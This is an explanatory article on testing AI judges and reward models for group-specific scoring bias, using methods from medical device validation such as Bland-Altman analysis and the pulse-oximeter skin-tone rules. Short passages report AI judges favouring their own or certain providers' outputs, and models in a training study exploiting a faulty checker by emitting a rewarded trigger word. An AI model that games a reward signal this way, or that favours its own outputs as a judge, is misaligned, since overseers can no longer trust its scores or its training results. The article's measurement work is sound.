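# Testing reward models and AI judges for scoring errors by input type, using methods from medical device validation

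## What it means for an automated judge to mis-score one kind of input

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares text in place of a person. Some judges are general-purpose chat models prompted with marking criteria. Others are reward models, which developers train on records of which of two answers people preferred. A reward model returns a number for any answer. Human marking is slow and costly, so judges have spread quickly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists large-scale benchmarking, continuous monitoring and rapid iteration among their uses. Arena (2026), which runs public leaderboards based on human votes, began in July to show automated ratings for models still waiting for votes.

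Developers also use judges' scores to train language models. As *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes, they usually train a reward model on human preferences and then optimize a second language model to earn high scores from it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a prompted judge in place of the reward model.

An automated judge can match people's scores well on average and still score one kind of text too high or too low, such as text in a certain dialect, on a certain topic, of a certain length or written by a certain model. Doctors have found the same problem in medical instruments, most recently in pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen and can err differently on dark and light skin.

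Dialect is a well-studied case for reward models. Mire and colleagues took a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, translated it by rule into African American Language, and checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American English, with the same correct answer each time. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently on average. The effects were small, and their direction depended on the task, so it could not be predicted from dialect alone. Algorithm problems scored higher in Standard American English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English.

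### Why such an error is worse than noise

Random error in a judge's mean score shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose a judge's error on a single answer averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's mean score will typically be off by about 0.1 points over 100 answers and by about 0.01 over 10,000. If the judge also scores every answer in one dialect half a point too low, the mean score for that dialect will still be about half a point too low after 10,000 answers. The larger sample only makes the wrong score look more certain. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of leaderboards that respond to doubtful rankings by running more comparisons.

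The effect on rankings can be large. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges re-judge 4,000 Arena comparisons that visitors had already voted on. They compared each judge's ranking of nine systems with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the judges. On the 23 pairs where voters chose one system at least 60% of the time, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each recovered the voters' preference on 22 with 25 verdicts per pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna failed to recover it on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

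With only nine systems, the rank correlation could not show whether these disagreements were random, but a breakdown by provider could. GPT-6 Luna chose Anthropic's systems far more often than voters did, and all five judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than voters did. Arena (2026) reports a related pattern in its own data, with AI judges picking their own responses 70% more often than people do.

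Using a stronger judge helps, but how much is unclear. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for long answers in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of preference for padded answers fell from 0.547 in a very small model to about 0.13 in much stronger ones, still above zero. In Han and Kim's data, the small Haiku 4.5 matched the human ranking more closely than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, larger models in the same family.

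In training, it also matters whether the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random faults mostly slowed learning. A fault that rejected correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. A fault that accepted any output containing a chosen word did lasting damage. Performance stalled below its normal level when the word was "Certainly" and fell to near zero when it was "python", as the model learned to write Python-like code ending in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and reached the same general conclusion, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

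Scoring a group too low can be harmful. Avoiding an output format doesn't make a model worse at arithmetic, but avoiding a dialect is itself a harm. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations toward White Mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language.

Some errors cancel in training. A common method scores several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their mean from each score, which removes any error that is the same for every answer. The gap that Yang measured depends on the wording of the question, and this method would remove it if it were the same for every answer. The method would not remove an error that depends on the answer, and it would not help on a leaderboard that averages scores over different prompts.

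### Difference, bias and limits of agreement

The vocabulary for these errors comes from medical measurement. A method comparison is a study in which two instruments measure the same items so that their readings can be compared. For a judge, the second instrument is a set of people, and the reference score is usually the average over several raters. Write J for the judge score of an item and R for its reference score. Then:

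- difference: d = J − R
- bias in a group of n items: b = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n
- differential bias between groups B and A: b(B) − b(A)
- limits of agreement: b − 1.96s and b + 1.96s, where s = √(Σ(dᵢ − b)² / (n − 1)) is the standard deviation of the differences

Bias here means the average difference across a group of answers and does not imply motive or prejudice. The limits of agreement give the range in which the difference for a single answer is likely to fall. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within these limits.

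In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge gave work that participants had produced with GPT-family models a mean score of 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52, a bias of +0.33. For Claude-family models, the means were 3.56 and 3.40, a bias of +0.16. The differential bias is therefore 0.17. The judge scored the GPT-family work 0.29 higher than the Claude-family work, but the human raters also scored it 0.12 higher, so only the remaining 0.17 of the gap is error.

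Repeatability is a separate property, which describes how consistently a rater or judge scores the same item more than once. Poor repeatability in either the rater or the judge limits how well the two can agree, but good repeatability doesn't ensure that they will. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison that Han and Kim repeated, yet it often disagreed with the human vote.

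### Three meanings of calibration

Writers on judges use "calibration" to mean three things. *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) uses it to mean checking an instrument's readings against known quantities. Judges have no known quantities to check against, so the nearest equivalent is a score that matches the human reference. Forecasters mean that probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the verdicts a judge gives with 80% confidence turn out right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean adjusting the instrument, for example by swapping the order of two answers or normalizing scores.

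A judge can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups of inputs. For example, verdicts given with 80% confidence may be right 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, which averages to 80% if the groups are equal in size. Subtracting the judge's overall bias from every score does not change the difference in bias between groups.

### Why correlation does not measure agreement

Bland and Altman wrote their paper because medical researchers kept validating new instruments with the correlation coefficient, r. In their example, seventeen people blew into a large meter and a miniature one, both of which measure peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. The correlation between the readings was 0.94. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, and the limits of agreement (with 1.96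 rounded to 2) ran from −79.7 to 75.5. The two meters could therefore differ by about 80 litres per minute for the same person, which Bland and Altman called unacceptable for clinical use.

Their main objection is that the correlation coefficient r equals 1 whenever the points lie on any rising straight line, but the two methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. Halving every reading from one instrument leaves r unchanged. A significance test adds nothing, since two methods designed to measure the same quantity will almost certainly be related. Correlation can also be high when the methods disagree badly. In one comparison of two ways to estimate gestational age, r was 0.85, yet babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

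Another objection to comparing groups by r is that r depends on how widely the sample is spread. In the flow data, r was 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute, 0.90 for those above and 0.94 for everyone together, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each half than in the whole. The same problem arises in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which tested a judge that rated whether two database records describe the same thing. The judge's rank correlation with human scores was between 0.228 and 0.412 for matching pairs and between 0.779 and 0.867 for non-matching pairs. But the human raters had scored every matching pair high, and so little spread lowers a correlation by itself, so the gap does not establish that the judge was worse on matching pairs.

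The reverse case is more dangerous, as a toy example shows. Groups A and B each contain five answers, with reference scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The judge matches the reference exactly in group A and scores every answer in group B one point too low. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores is 1 within each group. Across all ten answers, it is 0.94, the same as for the two flow meters.

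The judge orders answers perfectly within either group, but not when both groups enter one ranking. An answer from group B that deserves a 6 ties with an answer from group A that deserves a 5, and a system that writes mostly in the style of group B loses to one that is almost a full point worse. Correlation is therefore not enough even for the many users who need only the order of the answers, unless they rank each group separately.

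### How researchers validate judges now

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on judges and found that the choice of statistic depends on the type of score. Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores, for which researchers often report several correlations together. Seven concern choices between two answers, for which researchers usually report accuracy, agreement and win rates. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both correlation and agreement, first screening judges by correlation and then comparing their kappa with the average between human raters, 0.801.

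Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed share of exact matches and e the share that chance alone would produce. A weighted version penalizes large misses more than small ones. The intraclass correlation, which Li and colleagues list among the usual choices in healthcare, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items. One form ignores a constant offset between raters ("consistency") and another counts it ("absolute agreement"). Applied to the ten answers above, these statistics give:

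| Statistic | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Kappa with squared weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, unweighted | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.39 |
| Exact match | 100% | 0% | 50% |
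| Bias, in points | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The error can't be detected from the first three rows, even when they are computed for each group. The next two show it only slightly, and few readers would worry about a 0.80. Exact match and unweighted kappa fall sharply in group B, but they would fall about as much if the judge scored that group one point too high. Only the bias gives the error's size and direction, and it has to be computed for each group to do so.

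Accuracy and kappa also don't show the direction of a judge's errors when verdicts are pass or fail. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are equal on such data, so reporting all three adds no evidence, and that accuracy and kappa do not distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. For example, if half the answers in each of two groups of 100 deserve to pass, and the judge wrongly fails ten in the first group and wrongly passes ten in the second, accuracy is 0.90 and kappa is 0.80 in both groups, but the pass rates are 40% and 60%.

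Kappa can also differ between two groups of inputs when the judge is equally accurate on both. A judge that is right on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 in a group where half the answers are good, and 0.59 in a group where 90% are good. Li and colleagues cite a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of right and wrong verdicts, which would show whether a judge is strict or lenient. Their eleven-item checklist doesn't include reporting the judge's error by kind of input. Some studies are starting to report more than agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports bias alongside correlation, with a bias of +23.04 points for one judge and +9.54 for another. A few studies of search engines, including *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026),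 go further and draw Bland-Altman plots for AI judges.

To test a judge by kind of input, the tester first chooses the human reference and measures its repeatability, then defines the groups and collects the items. Before seeing any data, the tester sets the acceptance limit, which is the largest error or differential bias they will tolerate. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, found broad consensus among seven sets of recommendations that the limit should be set in advance. The limit and the expected spread of the differences between the judge's and raters' scores determine how many items each group needs. The raters and the judge then score the items. The tester plots the differences for each group and runs an equivalence test, which the judge passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the acceptance limit. If the judge fails, the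 tester has to correct it, restrict its use or replace it, and then test again on new items.

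## How pulse oximeters came to be tested by skin tone

The pulse oximeter is the closest medical parallel to a judge that mis-scores one kind of input. It is a quick, cheap substitute for a slow, invasive measurement. For years, manufacturers tested it mainly on its average error across all test subjects.

A pulse oximeter estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip or earlobe. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, and hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red, according to *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The oximeter compares the ratio of red to infrared light at two moments in the heartbeat,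 which should cancel the effect of anything that does not pulse, including skin pigment. It then converts the result to a saturation using a lookup table, which the FDA says manufacturers build from calibration data.

The cancellation appears to be incomplete. One possible reason is that melanin absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly, so light that has passed through dark skin is slightly redder than the lookup table accounts for. In Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) say there is still no consensus on how skin affects the reading or why only some oximeters seem to be affected. A tester with a trusted reference can measure the error without knowing its cause.

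The reference for an oximeter is the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, which a laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter measures directly. In a controlled desaturation study, healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, so their saturation falls in steps from near 100% to about 70%. At each step, staff draw blood from a catheter in an artery and record the oximeter reading at the same moment. The difference is the oximeter reading minus the blood value, in percentage points.

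### How a device could pass and still read too high

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test each device on ten or more healthy people and collect at least 200 paired readings. It said that at least two of the people, or 15% of the group if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term it did not define. It took the 15% from census figures on race.

Few manufacturers showed that they had followed even this. Sleep Review reported that a Johns Hopkins team searched FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color and found at least one in only 25% of the summaries since 2016. A summary can omit a test the manufacturer ran, so actual compliance may have been higher.

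The main measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, A = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n), where each d is the difference between an oximeter reading and the blood value, and n counts all readings from all participants. For an ordinary finger clip, A had to be below 3%. At exactly 3%, about 68% of readings fall within 3 points of the blood value if the errors are roughly normal. Because the errors are squared and pooled, A doesn't show whether readings were too high or too low, or which participants they came from.

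Suppose ten people give equal numbers of readings. For eight of them, the oximeter has no bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. For the two with dark skin, the errors have the same spread, but the device reads 4 points too high on average. The root-mean-square error across all ten is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20), or about 2.7 points, so the device passes.

Real devices have behaved much like this. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, tested 11 popular models on 34 healthy adults at UCSF. Five had an overall error above 3%. The six that met the limit had the following bias at saturations of 70 to 80%, by participants' skin pigmentation:

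| Device | Overall root-mean-square error | Bias, lightest third | Bias, medium third | Bias, darkest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonin Onyx Vantage 9590 | 2.0% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Masimo MightySat | 2.1% | +0.3 | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| Walgreens MD300CN350R | 2.4% | +0.4 | +0.4 | +4.3 |
| Zacurate CMS 500DL | 2.5% | +1.8 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| Walgreens OxyWatch C20 | 2.6% | +0.8 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Choice MMed MD300CN340 | 2.7% | +2.4 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

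Four of the six oximeters read at least 4 points too high in the darkest third. Each of those four figures is based on only 13 to 19 readings, so the values are uncertain, though for the MightySat even the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.1 points. The device with the largest overall error in the table had almost no differential bias. Ranking these oximeters by overall error would therefore be a poor way to identify those with similar bias on light and dark skin.

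An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes a patient look healthier than they are.

### The missed cases of 2020

Decades before the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratory studies had found that pulse oximeters were less accurate on dark skin. The problem drew wide attention only during the pandemic, when hospitals relied on oximeters to decide who needed oxygen. In December 2020, researchers published a comparison of oximeter readings and blood samples taken from the same hospital patients within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often oxygen saturation in the blood sample was below 88% when the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, a range that seems safe.

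At the University of Michigan's hospital, the oximeter missed low oxygen in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. In both sets of data, the rate was about three times as high in Black patients.

These figures measure harm more directly than a laboratory study does, but they are weaker evidence about the device. Saturation can change in ten minutes. For this reason, *Electronic health record data is unable to effectively characterize measurement error*, a simulation study with data from 198 intensive care patients, argues against using hospital records to quantify oximeter error. FDA adds that recorded race is a poor proxy for skin color, and that low oxygen may be more common in one group of patients than in another. If it is, that group will have more missed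 cases even when the oximeter is equally accurate in both.

Later work still found the effect but estimated it to be smaller. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 207,464 patients, which found that Black patients were 67% more likely than White patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed. The average bias in Black patients was about 1.2 points. An error this small still matters when doctors use a cutoff to decide whether to treat. Stanford University's *Pulse oximeter bias linked to gaps in care for Black patients* (2026) reports that Black patients received less follow-up care than White patients with the same readings.

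### The 2025 draft

The FDA issued a safety warning in 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft replacement for its 2013 recommendations. The draft keeps the desaturation study but changes nearly everything else about the test.

| | 2013 recommendation | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 or more | 150 or more |
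| Paired readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Participants with dark skin | Two or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% |
| Overall root-mean-square error, finger clip | Below 3% | Below 3%, with statistical significance |
| Largest difference in bias between skin-tone groups | No limit | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70 to 85% and below 1.5 points above 85%, with statistical significance |

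Staff group participants by comparing each person's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colors. Tones 1 to 4 make up the first group, 5 to 7 the second and 8 to 10 the third. Each group must include at least a quarter of the participants and be at least 40% male and 40% female, so that a difference between the sexes isn't mistaken for a difference between skin tones.

Leeb and colleagues found that an older visual scale often classified people as dark-skinned when instrument measurements showed that their skin was not dark. FDA therefore supplements matching by eye with an instrument reading, the individual typology angle. This angle combines the lightness and yellowness of the skin into one number, which is lower for darker skin. At least half of the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or lower at the forehead.

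A device has to meet three criteria:

- The root-mean-square error over all participants is below 3%.
- When each pair of skin-tone groups is compared, the largest difference in bias is below 3.5 points at saturations of 70 to 85% and below 1.5 points at higher saturations.
- The same two limits hold for the change in bias over 100 degrees of the typology angle, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

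The third criterion treats skin color as a continuous quantity, so the result does not depend on the cutoffs between groups. Separate limits for low and high saturations prevent a small average error from masking a large error at one end.

The words "with statistical significance" make this an equivalence test, which is much stricter than requiring only the measured difference to fall within the limits. If the measured difference between two groups above 85% saturation is 1.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7, the device fails because the interval crosses the limit of 1.5. The manufacturer has to prove that the difference is within the limit. Under a conventional test for a difference, the device would pass unless the study detected one, which a small, noisy study would be unlikely to do.

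Other rules keep a manufacturer from overstating its device's accuracy. No one whose data was used to calibrate the device may participate in the study. The analysis must include every enrolled participant and every pair of readings, even pairs with an invalid or missing reading, and the manufacturer must explain those gaps. FDA also wants Bland-Altman plots, which show the difference between each pair of readings against their average, with a separate color or symbol for each skin-tone group. A significant change to the algorithm that calculates saturation will probably require a new submission to FDA.

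Nearly all of this applies to an automated judge. Human raters replace the blood analyzer, although their scores are a noisier reference. Input types replace skin tones, and the range from bad answers to good ones replaces the range of saturations. The rule on calibration data becomes a rule against testing a reward model on comparisons from its training set. Refusals and unreadable verdicts are included in the results, and the judge needs a new test whenever the model behind it is updated.

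### The dispute over the draft

More than 50 parties commented on the draft. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA and the manufacturer Medtronic wanted FDA to follow the standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was then revising. They objected mainly to the number of participants, which was 150 in FDA's draft and 24 in ISO's standard. MDMA called 150 arbitrary and said it was derived from the data of one "borderline performing device". Both trade groups warned that testing laboratories could not handle such large studies and that shortages might follow, putting newborns and other patients at risk. AdvaMed added that makers of home oximeters might avoid the test by selling their products as wellness devices, which FDA does not generally review.

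The UCSF researchers run one of the laboratories that do this testing, partly for industry clients. They called the draft a significant improvement but shared the worry about the number of participants. The number needed depends on how much a device's readings scatter, so no single number suits every model. They preferred a study design that can stop early or add participants as data come in, which the draft allows but describes in little detail. They expected only one or two manufacturers could afford such studies soon.

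Their other objections concern what the test would measure. The limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points rest largely on assumptions and preliminary data from one or two oximeters. Only half of the participants in the darkest quarter must have skin that an instrument measures as dark, so a study could qualify with 12.5% of its participants meeting that standard. The draft also lets manufacturers warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and the signal, although some data suggest that warming can hide a difference in performance between skin tones. It asks manufacturers only to disclose signal strength.

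Abrams argued for the stricter rule on behalf of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Of 33 oximeters that UCSF had tested, 13 failed even the 2013 accuracy standard. Prices ranged from $10 to $5,999 and were not strongly related to accuracy. This weakens the argument that better devices must cost more, but not the objection to the cost of the studies themselves. He also wanted labels to give the measured difference between very light and very dark skin and the number of people tested, instead of FDA's proposed statement that the device performs comparably across skin tones. Buyers could then tell a device that barely passed from one with almost no difference between skin tones.

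The California Attorney General (2025) called any further delay in finalizing and enforcing the recommendations "unconscionable". He asked FDA to go further and require tests on patients with low oxygen. The UCSF researchers agreed that healthy volunteers are a poor stand-in for patients, but pointed out that stable low oxygen is rare in well-equipped hospitals. They instead proposed making laboratory conditions more like clinical ones.

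### What happened when 34 oximeters took the test

The best evidence on how the competing rules work in practice comes from UCSF itself. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 34 oximeters in desaturation studies and applied four sets of criteria to cohorts of 24 people. Two sets were already in use, and the other two were what the researchers expected from ISO and FDA, based on what those bodies had shared when the study began.

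| Rule | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017: root-mean-square error of 4% or less | 28 |
| FDA 2013: root-mean-square error of 3% or less | 22 |
| Expected ISO rule: overall error and differential bias | 21 |
| Expected FDA rule | 1 |

Not all of the 33 devices that failed the expected FDA rule are unfair to people with dark skin. Only 11 of the 34 devices tested read higher in dark skin than in light skin over the full range of saturations, so at least 22 failed without showing that difference. Some of those had too large an overall error, but cohort size is probably a large part of the explanation. The draft calls for 150 people, and a confidence interval from 24 people is about 2.5 times as wide as one from 150 people of the same mix. If a device has a measured difference of 0.5 points at high saturation, the interval with 24 people might be plus or minus 1.5 points,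 which reaches 2.0 and fails. With 150 people it would be about plus or minus 0.6, which reaches 1.1 and passes. More devices did pass when Hughes and colleagues used larger cohorts.

The result also complicates the manufacturers' position, because almost no current device would pass with 24 participants and FDA's standard of proof. Anyone who wants the smaller study therefore has to accept wider limits or weaker proof, or build devices whose readings scatter less.

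Hughes and colleagues also simulated choosing different participants from their pool. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the cohort. For those 18, the result of a single small study is partly luck, and a manufacturer could improve its chances of passing by running several studies and submitting the best one. The same is true of an AI judge tested on a few dozen items per group, and repeating that test with new items costs far less than recruiting new volunteers.

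### The new ISO standard and the unfinished FDA rule

ISO published its revised standard in April 2026. According to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the new edition requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum allowed root-mean-square error and, for the first time, requires manufacturers to determine differential bias. It defines differential bias as a measure of how much each participant's mean bias depends on "a factor". The factor can be a continuous quantity, such as the typology angle, so the definition covers more than the difference in bias between two groups.

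The numerical limits are not freely available. ISO's full text costs at least 259.90 euros through the German standards body DIN, and the free sample ends before the accuracy requirements. The 21 devices therefore passed the rule that Hughes and colleagues expected, which may differ from the one ISO adopted.

FDA still marks its 2025 document as a draft that is not for implementation, and even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency put finalizing the document among its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. FDA publishes documents in that tier if resources permit. Until the document is final, the 2013 recommendation to test ten people, two of them with dark skin, remains in place.

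## Choosing the human reference score

The blood analyzer used as the reference for an oximeter has little error. An AI judge's reference scores come from people, who often disagree by more than the error the tester is looking for. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three graders independently marked each of 45 solutions to German law exam cases. The highest and lowest grades for the same solution were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. *BenGER* also cites an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on Germany's scale of 0 to 18. Only 42% of the grades were within one point of the mean for that exam.

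The human reference score is the main weakness of the medical analogy. If an oximeter disagrees with the blood analyzer, the oximeter is almost certainly wrong, but if an AI judge disagrees with the human raters, either could be wrong, or both scores could be defensible.

### Who rates

The tester first has to decide what the raters will score. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts and found that the qualities being rated varied widely between studies. So a reference score for "quality" may measure different things in different studies.

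In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend using experts as raters where possible and highly trained crowd workers otherwise. They warn that a researcher could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak raters, and they want every study to report how well its raters agree. Expertise alone does not guarantee agreement. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report that chance-corrected agreement in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, was 0.41 among experts and 0.49 among crowd workers. The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round of rating.

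When the test concerns a dialect or a community, the tester also has to decide whether the raters should belong to it. Outsiders may misread an idiom or mark down a style that insiders find normal, and a judge trained on outsiders' ratings could have learned the same errors. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate-speech rating, the only person who recognizes a text as offensive often comes from an underrepresented group. Insiders can also err, for example by rating familiar writing too leniently.

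The safest design is to recruit both insiders and outsiders and compute the judge's bias relative to each group. Suppose answers in a dialect get a mean score of 3.8 from insiders and 3.3 from both outsiders and the judge. The judge's bias is then −0.5 relative to insiders and 0 relative to outsiders. Which figure matters depends on what the score is for. Insiders are the better reference for whether an answer helps speakers of the dialect, but membership matters much less for whether a calculation is correct.

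### How many raters per item

One rater's score for an item can be written as r = t + c + e. Here t is the score the item deserves or, in matters of taste, the average over everyone whose opinion should count. The term c is an error that all the raters share for that kind of item, and e is the rater's own error, with variance σ². The mean of k raters is then:

R = t + c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

If the raters' own errors are independent, their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The shared error c stays the same however many raters there are.

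The German grades show the size of the effect. The lowest and highest of three draws from a normal distribution are on average 1.69 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 23.9 points implies a σ of about 14. The last column adds a hypothetical shared error of −5 points.

| Raters per solution | Standard deviation of the mean due to raters' own errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | −5 |
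| 3 | 8.2 | −5 |
| 6 | 5.8 | −5 |
| 12 | 4.1 | −5 |

The measured bias is the judge's true bias minus c. If the judge and the raters all mark a dialect 5 points too low, the measured bias is 0 and the judge looks unbiased. A judge with no bias would have a measured bias of +5 and look too generous. More raters of the same kind, or more items, would not reveal the error.

Raters also differ in strictness. Scoring more items does not average this out, because a strict rater is strict every time. But if every rater scores items from both groups and is equally strict with both, the strictness cancels when the tester subtracts one group's bias from the other's. If the stricter raters score only group B, their strictness will look like differential bias in the judge.

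If each item gets k ratings and the total budget is N ratings, the variance of a group's measured bias is (kv + σ²) / N, where v is the variance of the judge's errors and σ² is the variance of the rater noise in a single rating. This is smallest when k is 1, so extra money is better spent on new items than on more raters per item. But one rating per item gives no estimate of σ. Averaging several ratings also reduces rater noise, which widens the limits of agreement and flattens the slope when a tester regresses judge scores on reference scores. Three raters per item is a reasonable compromise.

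Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks lack data on how well human raters agree with themselves. A tester can collect this data by having each rater rescore perhaps 30 items after a few weeks. The standard deviation of the differences between a rater's first and second scores, divided by √2, estimates that rater's random error on a single score.

### What the raters should not know

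Raters should not see the judge's score before giving their own. If seeing it moves their scores closer to the judge's, the differences between the two shrink and a biased judge can pass.

The raters should also not know who or what wrote an answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description of it that was accurate, flattering or unflattering. Before using the model, those who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The difference was smaller after three tasks but remained, even though the quality of the work did not depend on the description. These participants rated a model as a whole, so the effect on scores for single answers may be smaller. Even a small effect would matter in a test of whether a judge favors one developer's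 models, because the raters' expectations would add a shared error to the reference score.

Blinding has limits. Raters may still recognize an author's style after the name is removed, and they cannot score an answer written in a dialect without seeing the dialect.

### Which scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Six language models did the same, and both people and models could give fractional scores. The average human and average model scores agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

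The 0 to 5 scale's advantage did not come from being coarser, since fractional scores were allowed. People and models seem to use the same range of numbers differently. Even a single model was inconsistent across scales on open-ended writing. Both panels were highly reliable on every scale, so agreement among several AI judges is not a substitute for agreement with people.

A scale of 0 to 5 is a sensible default, but the best scale varied between benchmarks, so a small pilot is worthwhile. The human raters and the AI judge should use the same scale, because converting scores afterwards adds an error of unknown size.

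### How to combine the ratings

The mean of the raters' scores fits the definition of bias best, because a dissenting rater's score still affects it. In a majority vote, two outsiders who agree always outvote one insider.

Any single reference score is misleading if several scores are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If raters have to choose one label, some who see both readings will pick "toxic" and others "not toxic". A judge that resolves the same ambiguity differently will seem to disagree with them. If such items are more common in one group, the apparent disagreement can look like differential bias.

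Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, instead of only one. They compared the two methods on 11 rating tasks, with eight commercial models as judges. On a toxicity task, the usual single-label method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. With sets of reasonable labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones. But the human data contained only single labels, so the researchers had to simulate the sets, using a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The choice of method could make a 30% difference, but the effect might be smaller with real raters.

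They make four recommendations:

- Write instructions that settle the doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it.
- Where that is impossible, collect all the labels each rater finds reasonable.
- If single labels already exist, collect both kinds for a small subset. In their experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
- If only single labels are available, compare the distribution of human labels with the distribution of judge labels instead of comparing majority votes.

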